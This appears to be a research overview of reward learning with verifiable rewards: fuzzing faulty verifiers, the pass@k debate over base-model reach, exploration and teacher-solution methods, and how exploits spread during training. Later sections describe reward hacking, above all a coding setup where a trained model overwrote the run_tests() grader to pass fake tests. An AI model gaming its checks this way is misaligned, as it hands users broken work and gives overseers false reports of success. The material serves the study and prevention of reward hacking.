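Programmers find bugs by "fuzzing" software, which means feeding it large numbers of generated inputs and looking for failures. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to verifiers, the automatic checkers that supply rewards in RLVR. The method generates answers known to be right or wrong, runs them through the verifier and a stricter version of it, and examines every answer that the verifier accepts but the stricter version rejects.

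Ray planted common mistakes in three kinds of verifier. The mathematics checker, which accepted the first number anywhere in an answer, passed 83% of the wrong answers. A checker for structured tool calls passed 87%, and a code checker 56%. These rates are high because the generated answers targeted the planted mistakes. A test of math-verify, an existing open-source checker, is more informative. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray had labelled wrong, all of which contained the correct value but didn't present it as a final answer. Some designers would consider those answers acceptable.

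Fuzzing also showed which repairs mattered most. Requiring a marked final answer cut the mathematics checker's error rate from 83% to 23%. Rejecting programs that merely printed the expected text cut the code checker's error rate from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests brought it to zero on the generated cases.

Ray then compared an evolutionary search, which kept and mutated high-scoring answer templates, with a policy gradient that had one logit per template. Both optimised against the faulty mathematics checker and reached an average reward of 0.97, with 15% of answers correct for the evolutionary search and 17% for the policy gradient. Their results were just as close on tool calls.

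This comparison tests amplification but is a poor test of discovery, because exploits were easy to find on the mathematics task. Random search found one within two queries in 94 of 100 trials. If the queries were independent, each had about a three-in-four chance of hitting an exploit, far above the one-in-a-thousand starting rate in the earlier examples.

Fuzzing can show that a verifier accepts certain wrong answers, but not how often a particular model would produce them. To estimate the starting rate, designers can sample answers from the untrained model and compare how the two verifiers grade them. If 10,000 samples contain no exploit, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a training run with a million rollouts would sample exploits about 300 times.

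## Mathematics training and the reach of the base model

Sampling a model thousands of times before training can produce correct solutions as well as exploits. Researchers have done this with mathematics problems to find out whether RLVR gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. They call the model before RLVR the base model. Their results are also relevant to exploits, because a checker gives the same reward for a correct solution and for an exploit that passes the check.

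### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 or pass@1,024 shows which problems a model can solve given many attempts. If each answer is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The same formula gives the chance of sampling an exploit at least once in k attempts.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers generate n answers (at least k of them), count the c correct ones and calculate

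pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. Suppose a model gives 10 answers and 2 are correct. There are 120 ways to choose three of the answers, and 56 of them include only wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the simpler formula gives 49%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

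### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) compared models before and after RLVR. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on six benchmarks ranging from school problems (GSM8K) to 30 questions from a US competition (AIME 2024). The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem (k = 1). As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming and on mathematics problems with pictures.

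A model can improve on average while losing the ability to solve some problems. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. From k = 14 onwards, however, the base model has the higher average pass@k, and at k = 256 it reaches 99.7% while the trained model stays at 50%. The second problem is easy to lose because, at a 2% success rate, all eight answers in a group of eight fail 85% of the time. Such a group provides no training signal, and updates from other problems can push the success rate down.

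Yue and colleagues followed this over time by training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on olympiad-level problems:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

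On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six algorithms tested instead produced models slightly ahead of the base model at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%), although GRPO's lead had disappeared by step 300.

The trained models solved few problems that their starting models had not solved. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On one part of a programming benchmark, a trained model solved 20 problems, 19 of which its starting model had also solved.

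Some obvious remedies did little. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's didn't close the gap. A small KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy near the base model, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 helped slightly at large k, though that run was also shorter.

### Questions kept, gained and lost

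A model that starts solving one question but stops solving another keeps the same average score, so *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares results question by question. It defines a model's empirical support as the set of questions for which at least one sampled answer passes the checker. This set depends on the number of answers sampled per question, which was 4,096 or 8,192 for most of the mathematics and at least 1,024 for the other subjects.

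| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Some questions move between these columns by chance, because a model that solves a question once in 8,000 attempts may solve it in one test and miss it in the next. But if training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be about equal. The gap for Phi-4 could easily be due to chance, while the gaps for the two ProRL models are far too large for that.

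The number of questions lost also grew during training. Wu and colleagues trained another 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested it on olympiad problems with 256 samples per question. After 30 steps it had gained 13 questions and lost 22. After 300 steps it had gained 5 and lost 61. On two harder benchmarks, the model did better than its starting point partway through training but worse at the end, so researchers' conclusions can depend on when they stop a run.

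### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k can overstate the ability of a model that guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of getting a given question right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore count an answer only if its reasoning is also correct. Their measure is CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The measure uses the same estimator but replaces c with the number of correct answers that also have correct reasoning. If only one of the two correct answers in the earlier example had correct reasoning, the score at k = 3 would fall from 53% to 30%.

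"Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs" compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, using a smaller language model to check each piece of reasoning several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. On CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are right, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that exam came out after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was much less apparent on MATH500 and AMC23, which the base model could already solve in a few tries, and there was none on Minerva.

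This weakens the case that RLVR adds nothing, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 GSM8K problems it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also saw the curves cross in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes a full set of tests. Wen and colleagues mainly tested one pair of models, using a judge whose verdicts on the same reasoning sometimes conflicted.

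Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely on average if sound reasoning leads to an accepted answer more often than unsound reasoning does. If a loophole in the checker causes unsound reasoning to be accepted more often, then by the same algebra GRPO makes unsound reasoning more likely.

### Longer training and problems that start at zero

Another reply is that the early experiments were too small. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) trains for much longer on a wider range of tasks. BroRL widens the search by sampling many more answers to each problem. Both papers report gains beyond the base model. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL reported new reasoning patterns but also a loss in pass@k.

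Wu and colleagues, whose team included four of the ProRL researchers, found both effects. Most of the 48 questions that the second ProRL model gained were outside mathematics. On graph-colouring puzzles with 20 vertices, the base model solved none in one attempt, while the first ProRL model solved 88%. With 4,096 attempts, the base model solved 90% and ProRL solved 100%. Formatting explains part of ProRL's apparent advantage on such puzzles. ProRL had trained on them and usually wrote answers in the form the checker expected, while the base model often didn't. Wu and colleagues therefore clarified the prompts and accepted more formats before comparing the models.

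The DELTA benchmark, from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), consists of artificial programming tasks, including families that a model never solves in a large number of attempts. During training, reward stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy rose abruptly to almost perfect. In practical terms, this is strong evidence for new abilities, but some attempt must have earned a different reward from the others before learning could start, either through a rare full success or through partial credit for an incomplete program. The toy model also predicts a long plateau followed by a jump for a behaviour that starts out rare.

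### The dispute in 2026

Work from 2026 has shifted the dispute towards how a model might reach a solution that it almost never produces. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR makes the model better at small sub-tasks it can already solve, and that the model then combines them into solutions it didn't have before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will complete the whole problem 36% of the time, even if it never solved that problem during training. The seekers in hide-and-seek learned box surfing in a similar way, after first learning to use ramps.

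*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses problems where every answer fails, which leaves ordinary RLVR nothing to learn from. According to its title, a curriculum can take a model past this limit. The paper sets a reasonable standard for such claims, which is that the trained model should solve problems that the base model couldn't solve with the same large number of samples.

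*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses at large k occur on problems that the base model can solve with repeated attempts, but not reliably. The base model has few solutions to lose on problems beyond its reach. The paper's remedy protects the solutions that the base model finds unreliably, but doesn't add any that it lacks.

None of this has settled the question, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described it as debated in October 2026. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as within the base model's reach. If training raises a solution's frequency from one in a million attempts to one in three, the base model could technically already produce it, but no one would ever have seen it. The other part is about scale. Yue, Wu, Wen and their colleagues all tested open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and much larger training runs may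 behave differently.

### What poor coverage costs

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, give this limit a mathematical form. They measure how well the base model covers good answers with a coverage coefficient:

C = the largest value of π*(y) / π_base(y) over all prompts and answers y

Here π* is the best policy under a reward with a KL penalty, and π_base is the base model. If the best policy gives some answer half the time and the base model gives it once in a million attempts, C is at least 500,000. C is roughly the number of answers someone must draw from the base model to get a good one by chance.

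Their analysis separates two costs, the number of answers a method generates and the number it scores. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm in their framework must generate at least about

min(C, e^(R/β))

answers, where R is the maximum reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The second term is a cap. With a strong penalty, even the best policy can't move far from the base model, so a good result under that objective doesn't require very rare answers.

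Methods that simply sample and update may have to score about C answers as well as generate them, but an algorithm that deliberately seeks informative answers can score far fewer, a number that doesn't depend on C. The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, generates many answers with the base model and picks a varied selection to score. This saves a lot of work if each score requires a human expert or a slow proof checker, but the base model still has to generate the rare answer.

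The proof covers a simplified model in which training adjusts only one layer of weights on top of fixed features. It concerns the hardest problems of that kind, so it doesn't predict how much work any particular task will take. Foster and colleagues also describe how, under further assumptions, an algorithm that explores one token at a time can get around the bound, because it needs good coverage only of each next token, not of the whole answer. In the 20-step problem, a method that could check every step separately would need about two tries per step instead of about a million tries at the whole problem. Salimans and Chen's backward method for Montezuma's Revenge took advantage of the same difference.

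### Rewarding unusual answers

Foster was also part of a team that tried deliberate exploration on real language models. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, add a novelty bonus to the reward for a correct answer. Because exact repeats are too rare to count, as in Atari games, they average the model's internal activity over all the tokens of an answer, which gives a vector h, and calculate

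bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + the sum of h hᵀ over the answers in the group

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps Σ invertible. The bonus is large when h points in a direction that few other answers share. For example, take λ = 1 and eight answers with vectors of length 1. If seven have the same vector and the eighth is at right angles to them, each of the seven gets a bonus of 1/8 and the eighth gets 1/2.

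Tuyls and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using GRPO, with and without the bonus. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the plain GRPO model did in 256. Across three benchmarks, it matched or beat the base model at large k, where plain GRPO fell behind the base model. The bonus also led the model to answers that were less likely under the base model, whereas plain GRPO led to answers that were more likely.

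The method depends on the quality of the model's representations. In a separate test without training, Tuyls and colleagues used the vectors to choose varied answers from a large pool. With strong models, this almost always took fewer checks to find a correct answer than random selection did, but with a 0.5-billion-parameter model it made no difference or did worse. The method didn't help at high temperature either, probably because incoherent text looks novel, which is the noisy-television problem in text form.

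### Protecting unlikely words

Exploration can also fail because training removes the words that start a new line of thought. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* that a model trained with GRPO gradually stops sampling words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "however" when their probability is low. These words often appear in failed answers, and GRPO penalises every token of a failed answer.

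An entropy bonus is a poor remedy because it also raises the probability of irrelevant words. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding one lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 57.4% to 50.4%. On an older 32-billion-parameter model, it lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 23.3%.

Huang and colleagues instead protect selected tokens, with a method they call Lp-Reg. At each position, they discard every token whose probability is below 2% of the most likely token's, and rescale the rest to sum to one. If the top token has a probability of 80%, the cutoff is 1.6%, so the filter keeps "wait" at 3% and removes a stray word at 0.1%. A KL penalty then discourages the policy from eliminating the remaining tokens. The penalty applies only where the sampled token passed the filter, was among the least likely 0.5% or 1% in the batch, and belonged to an answer with a negative advantage.

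Lp-Reg reached 60.2% on the 14-billion-parameter model, against 57.5% for the next best method, and training on the larger model stayed stable for 3,000 steps. Performance collapsed without the filter. These scores are the best average accuracy from each run, so they show that the method keeps training productive for longer, but not that it widens the set of problems the model can solve.

### Searching a base model for loopholes

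The coverage limit applies to exploits as well as to solutions. The near-complete overlap that Yue and colleagues found suggests that most exploits a model learns in ordinary RLVR will already appear occasionally in its base model's outputs. Sampling the base model before training should therefore reveal many of them.

A clean result still can't prove that the probability is zero. Wu and colleagues' formula puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about 3/n after n clean samples. To be 95% confident that a training run would produce fewer than one exploit on average, designers would need about three times as many clean samples as the run has rollouts.

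The sampling settings also matter. Yue and colleagues trained at a temperature of 1 but tested at 0.6, which favours likely tokens. If a token has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at the training temperature and one other token has almost all the remaining probability, the rare token's probability drops to about 1 in 100,000 at 0.6. They also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability and would exclude the rare token. These settings are reasonable for measuring mathematical ability, but a search for exploits should use the settings of the training run.

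Even a very large test describes only the model as it was before training. As the model gets better at each step, it can become able to find an exploit that takes 20 steps, just as it can with a hard solution. Experiments published in April 2026 show that a model can influence what it explores during training. Exploration bonuses also make rare exploits easier to find, since an unusual answer that fools the checker earns both the ordinary reward and the novelty bonus. Tuyls and colleagues list exploration without reward hacking, in tasks that have no reliable checker, as an open problem.

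## Training on solutions from another model

A model that almost never solves a problem can still learn from a solution it didn't write. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, a method that adds a stronger model's solutions directly to the GRPO group. With LUFFY, a weak model kept improving on problems where purely on-policy training had stalled.

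### How LUFFY works

Yan and colleagues collected about 45,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. They kept only solutions that an automatic checker marked correct. For each problem, the student model writes seven answers, and LUFFY, their training method, adds DeepSeek-R1's solution as the eighth. The checker scores all eight, and LUFFY calculates their advantages as GRPO does, but without dividing by the standard deviation.

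The student imitates the teacher most on problems it can't yet solve. If all seven of the student's answers fail, the teacher's solution gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. With on-policy GRPO, the student would have learned nothing from that problem. If four of the seven succeed, the teacher's advantage drops to 0.375, the same as each of the student's correct answers gets. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero.

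### Importance weights

The policy gradient is an average over the student's own answers, but the eighth answer came from the teacher. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying the answer's contribution by

w = student's probability / teacher's probability

Suppose the student gives a solution a probability of 0.001 and the teacher gives it 0.5. The weight is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, or 1/500. The teacher writes this solution 500 times as often as the student does, but each copy counts 1/500 as much, so the average update is the same as if the student had sampled its own answers. The student gets many small updates instead of one large update per thousand answers, but the solution doesn't spread any faster on average.

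Exact weights can also be very large or very small, because the weight of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' weights. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% less likely under the student than under the teacher, the product is about 0.00004, and if each is 1% more likely, it is about 21,000. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rejected exact weights because of this variance and tested clipped per-token weights instead. Some of those weights were around 0.001, which shrank the gradient, and the gradient later spiked.

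PPO's usual clipping doesn't increase the weight of a rare solution, because for a positive advantage it limits only large ratios and leaves a ratio of 0.002 unchanged. A minimum weight of 0.1 would help by making the solution count 50 times as much, as though the student wrote it 5% of the time.

LUFFY reshapes the weights. Yan and colleagues first set the teacher's probability to 1, so that they can use existing solutions without recomputing how likely the teacher was to write them. The weight of each token is then simply the student's probability for it, x. They replace x with x/(x + 0.1), which changes the push on the token's log-probability from x to 0.1x/(x + 0.1)². Ordinary imitation, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), gives every token the same push:

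| Student's probability for the teacher's token | Push without reshaping | Push with reshaping | Push in imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0098 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1 |

Without reshaping, a token with probability 0.5 gets 500 times the push of a token with probability 0.001. Reshaping reduces this ratio to about 14.

A minimum weight and reshaping both bias the update, so it no longer follows the gradient of the student's expected reward. It favours the teacher's solution over an equally good one that the student might have found. But the method works because of this bias. With an unbiased correction, the teacher's solutions would on average influence training only as much as if the student had sampled them itself.

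Yan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 45.5 with on-policy training and 44.4 with teacher solutions but no reshaping. Reshaping raised the average to 47.8, and also removing PPO's clipping from the student's own answers raised it to 50.1. Neither change helped when the model trained without teacher solutions.

### The weak model and a faulty baseline

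Yan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B, which is much weaker at mathematics. On-policy training worked on problems that DeepSeek-R1 could solve within 2,000 tokens. When they raised the limit to 4,000 tokens, the on-policy reward fell to zero, while LUFFY's reward rose steadily. The final LUFFY model was still poor. After training on the easier set, it averaged 13.2 on the benchmarks, compared with 9.6 for on-policy training and 17.1 for Meta's instruction-tuned version.

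In the original comparison, LUFFY also beat imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced that result largely to two bugs in the software for imitation training. One passed only the first part of each batch's gradient to the optimiser, and the other gave examples the wrong weights. Without the bugs, the order reversed. These are average scores for the Qwen model on the same six benchmarks:

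| Training | Yan and colleagues | Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.1 | 52.2 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 57.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 46.3 |

In Limozin and colleagues' experiments on Llama, imitation followed by reinforcement learning averaged 43.7 on five benchmarks, while LUFFY averaged 14.4. LUFFY's training reward hardly rose in 500 steps. Yan and colleagues had reported a steady rise, but they used easier problems and a simpler prompt, because Llama couldn't follow the full one. Limozin and colleagues used the full problem set and prompt. They ran LUFFY only once per model, though the gaps are much larger than the variation between their other runs. Teacher solutions can restart stalled training, but LUFFY is probably not the best way to use them.

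### Four ways to use outside solutions

Imitation before reinforcement learning can raise a behaviour's starting rate from almost zero, because imitation's push on a token doesn't shrink when the student model assigns the token a low probability. After imitation, Llama's training reward was about 60% at the start of reinforcement learning, while LUFFY's never exceeded 30%.

The main drawback is that the model's solutions become less varied, especially when there is little training data. When Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned on one solution for each of 1,000 hard problems, entropy fell to as low as 0.01 during the reinforcement learning that followed, and pass@64 dropped after about 100 steps. Entropy stayed roughly constant for Limozin and colleagues, who used 46,000 solutions.

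Some newer methods train the student on solutions that are closer to what it would write itself. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) mixes expert solutions with the model's own reasoning before training on them. *TREK* (2026) selects the verified teacher solutions to which the student assigns the highest probability and trains on them briefly. This training succeeds if the student can then reach similar solutions unaided, so that ordinary GRPO can continue from there.

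Some reinforcement learning methods, such as LUFFY, add a teacher model's solutions to the student's own attempts, so that a group includes a success even when all the student's attempts fail. Unlike in a separate imitation stage, the teacher's influence on each problem fades automatically as the student learns to solve it.

A replay buffer stores the model's own rare successes, which ordinary GRPO discards after one round of updates, so that later groups can include them. In *ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025), half of each training batch consists of problems from the buffer, each with one stored success and seven new answers. With replay, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 48.3 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.3 with on-policy training. Replay also stabilised Llama-3.1-8B on data where on-policy training collapsed. However, when three-quarters of the batch came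 from the buffer, performance fell below the on-policy baseline.

Replay lets a model keep learning from solutions it has already found, but it can't produce new ones. Late in the Qwen run, the model had solved only about half of the problems at least once, so the buffer held no solutions to the rest. *RLEP* (2025) fills its buffer with verified successes from an earlier training run, which gives the new run a head start but still depends on what the earlier run found.

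With part of a solution supplied, the student can start close enough to the reward to find the rest by sampling, much as the agent did from Salimans and Chen's saved games in Montezuma's Revenge. Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 problems that their version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed in all 512 attempts. They kept sampling from the model until they had one correct solution to each problem. They cut each solution at random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and trained the model both to continue from those points and to solve the original problems from the start. The gradient excludes the supplied opening, and the student samples everything after it, so training needs no importance weights.

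With the same total compute, including the initial sampling, the model solved more than three times as many of the original problems as it did with imitation followed by reinforcement learning. This doesn't contradict the results of Limozin and colleagues, who had far more solutions to imitate. Setlur and colleagues expect that a much larger set of solutions would reduce the problems with imitation.

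The model also improved on problems without the supplied openings, even when it had trained only on problems with them. It did more than copy the openings. On one problem, many openings mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in nearly 90% of its continuations. During training it used that theorem less and less, and came to favour another that it had initially used less than 2% of the time.

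The opening has to be long enough to give the student a reasonable chance. Setlur and colleagues found that accuracy often stayed near zero until the opening revealed a key idea, then jumped. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) therefore adjusts the opening's length during training. If the student succeeds half the time, fewer than 1% of eight-answer groups have the same reward for every answer.

### When the teacher only scores

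On-policy distillation also uses a teacher, but the student writes all the answers. The teacher then scores each token by how likely it would have been to write that token at that point. *Muted Distillation* (2026) gives the advantage as

A = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

This gives the student much more information than a single reward for the whole answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a student that answers "21" to an arithmetic problem. A pass-or-fail reward indicates that the answer is wrong, but not whether the student used the wrong order of operations or made an arithmetic error. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose public reports describe this kind of training.

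However, the sampling limit still applies. Suppose a teacher chooses equally between two methods, while the student uses the second only once in 1,000 attempts. The rare method gets an advantage of log(0.5/0.001), or 6.2, while the common method gets −0.7. In the two-behaviour toy model, the gap of 6.9 between these advantages makes the rare method grow about seven times as fast as it would with a pass-or-fail reward, but its growth is still proportional to p². If the student instead starts by using the method once in a million attempts, the method is 1,000 times rarer, but the gap only doubles, to 13.8.

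Scoring tokens that the student didn't sample helps only a little. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) explains that comparing every possible next token takes a lot of compute, so most researchers score only the sampled token or the student's most likely ones. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) scores only the top 16 tokens. Even a full comparison covers only the points that the student's own answers reach.

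*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found that distillation raised small students' accuracy on a single attempt, but never to the level they could already reach in many attempts. At most an eighth of the gain came from problems the students had never solved in their earlier samples.

A better teacher doesn't necessarily remove the limit. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tried four teachers on a 1.7-billion-parameter student, and the teacher that scored highest itself was the least effective. A teacher's effectiveness depended on whether it gave higher probabilities to the tokens in the student's correct answers than to those in its wrong ones. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that the teacher should reason in a way compatible with the student's and have abilities that are new to the student.

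### Exploits in borrowed solutions

Any method that helps a model learn rare correct solutions from borrowed data also helps it learn exploits in that data, provided that the reward accepts them. LUFFY uses the same checker, Math-Verify, to select the teacher's solutions and to reward the student, so a wrong solution that the checker accepts passes the filter and then earns a positive advantage whenever the student mostly fails. Ray's fuzzing had already found answers that this checker accepted but arguably should have rejected. Reshaping also strengthens unlikely tokens in exploits as well as in clever proofs.

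Replay has already caused a mild version of this problem. Zhan and colleagues found that models sometimes added unnecessary code to mathematics answers, and that these answers were less likely to contain sound reasoning. On problems of medium difficulty, a judge model approved the reasoning in 54.5% of correct answers with code and 64.7% of those without. Replaying flawed answers reinforced the habit, which they call a "snowball effect". They reduce it by replaying the stored answer with the lowest entropy, but that wouldn't remove an exploit the model writes confidently.

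Partial solutions could also spread an exploit, because strategies that a model learns when given the start of a solution can carry over to problems where it starts from scratch. The model moved away from the Erdős–Gallai theorem because other approaches earned more reward, and it would have no such reason to abandon a successful exploit. On-policy distillation avoids copying the teacher's text, but *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher's scores as a reward. If the teacher gives high scores to a bad answer that the student occasionally writes, training can make that answer more frequent, as with any other exploit.

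Training on another model's solutions can also show the student an exploit long before it would have found one by itself. If one in 1,000 of the teacher's solutions contained an exploit, LUFFY's 45,000 solutions would include about 45 examples of it, even if the student would never have produced one. Researchers have found exploits in distilled data, so designers have good reason to screen the teacher's solutions with a stricter checker than the one that supplies the reward.

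## A test-overwriting loophole in coding training

A language model can also find an exploit without examples from another source. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a model on programming problems where an answer could replace the tests that graded it. In their first set of runs, published in December 2025, 0.09% of answers used the exploit at the start, and it took over after 80 to 100 training steps. These two figures make it possible to estimate how much of the delay was discovery and how much was amplification.

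### The loophole

The model was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and answered without writing out its reasoning first. It trained on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The researchers had removed the problems it already solved in all 16 attempts, and it solved the rest about 20% of the time. An answer earned 3 points for passing all the tests and half a point for being valid code.

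The grading software defined the tests in a function called `run_tests()`, ran the model's code, and then called `run_tests()`. In Python, a second definition of a function replaces the first, so if the model's code included its own `run_tests()`, the software called that version instead. The prompt mentioned that a function with this name would evaluate the solution, but not that the model's code could replace it.

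Wong and colleagues count an answer as a hack if it passes its own version of the tests but fails the real ones. Some answers replaced the tests but also solved the problem, and others failed even their own tests, so neither kind counts as a hack.

Some replacement tests returned immediately without testing anything, some printed results without checking them, and some listed wrong expected values that matched a wrong solution. Programmers often add a few example tests below their code, so an untrained model could plausibly write such a test function now and then without aiming to cheat. Many of the hacks weren't disguised. In the 2026 runs without countermeasures, around the time hacking took hold, 42% of hacks included a comment that the code was broken, incomplete or inefficient, and these still earned the same 3.5 points as a correct solution.

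### From one answer in 1,100 to most of them

The December runs used GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 answers per problem and 256 per step. The researchers counted a run as hacking once hacks outnumbered correct answers in a training step. Every run without countermeasures met this threshold, usually after 80 to 100 steps.

In the final evaluation, about 79% of the trained models' answers were hacks. Another 14% solved the problem but still replaced the tests. The hacking rate was close to 0% both before training and after training on the same problems without the loophole. The evaluation used other names for the test function, such as `verify_answer`, so the models had learned to replace whatever function the prompt named.

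Late in some runs, correct answers that replaced the tests became less common and hacks took their place. This makes sense because once an answer has replaced the tests, a correct solution earns no more reward than a wrong one, so the model gains no reward by solving the problem.

### How long discovery took

At a rate of 0.09%, a batch of 256 answers contains 0.23 hits on average. The chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.9991^256, or about 21%.

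| Training steps | Answers sampled | Average number of hits | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0.23 | 21% |
| 5 | 1,280 | 1.2 | 68% |
| 10 | 2,560 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 20 | 5,120 | 4.6 | 99% |

The first hit therefore probably came within the first ten steps, and nearly all the remaining delay was the time training took to amplify the exploit. This estimate is based on 256 answers per step, and Wong and colleagues confirm that they sampled 16 answers to each of 16 problems.

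Hacking spread quickly once it started. In the 2026 runs, the model was solving about 35% of problems by the time hacking took over, so hacks had to grow from 0.09% to more than 35% of answers. That is between eight and nine doublings, or about one every ten steps if growth was steady. Growth was probably slower at first, as in the toy model, where the first doubling takes longest. Even if the rate had stayed at 0.09% for the first 50 steps, the model would have produced about 12 hacks in that time, so that many may have been enough to start the growth.

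This calculation has three weak points. One is that the 0.09% includes failed attempts to hack as well as successful ones. If only one attempt in ten earned the reward, the chance of at least one rewarded hack would pass 50% after about 30 steps, and the time taken to discover the hack would explain a good part of the delay.

The calculation also treats answers as independent, but hacks may cluster on certain problems. At 16 problems per step, one pass through all 992 took 62 steps. If the model initially hacked on only one problem, that problem could have taken up to 62 steps to come up. Milder clustering matters much less, because with ten such problems, the first would come up after about six steps on average.

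The most serious weakness is the starting rate. The December test set had 113 problems, and the researchers sampled ten answers to each, or 1,130 in total. One answer in 1,130 is 0.09%, so if the starting rate came from this test, it rests on a single answer, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.002% to 0.5%. At the low end, a run would have an even chance of producing no exploits in its first 120 steps.

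The timing of the runs is better evidence for amplification. Hacking took hold at around steps 80 to 100 in all of them. If most of the time before that had passed without a single hack, with an average of 90 steps to the first one, only about 8% of runs would have had their first hack between steps 80 and 100. Quick discovery followed by gradual growth fits the timing much better.

### Easier problems slow the spread

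The 2026 experiments let us separate the two stages more directly. Wong and colleagues ran each setting for 400 steps with ten random seeds. On the original problems, the model hacked in all ten runs without countermeasures. On an easier set of the same size, where the model started with 49% accuracy instead of 20%, it hacked in only six of the ten, and hacking took hold about 70 steps later on average.

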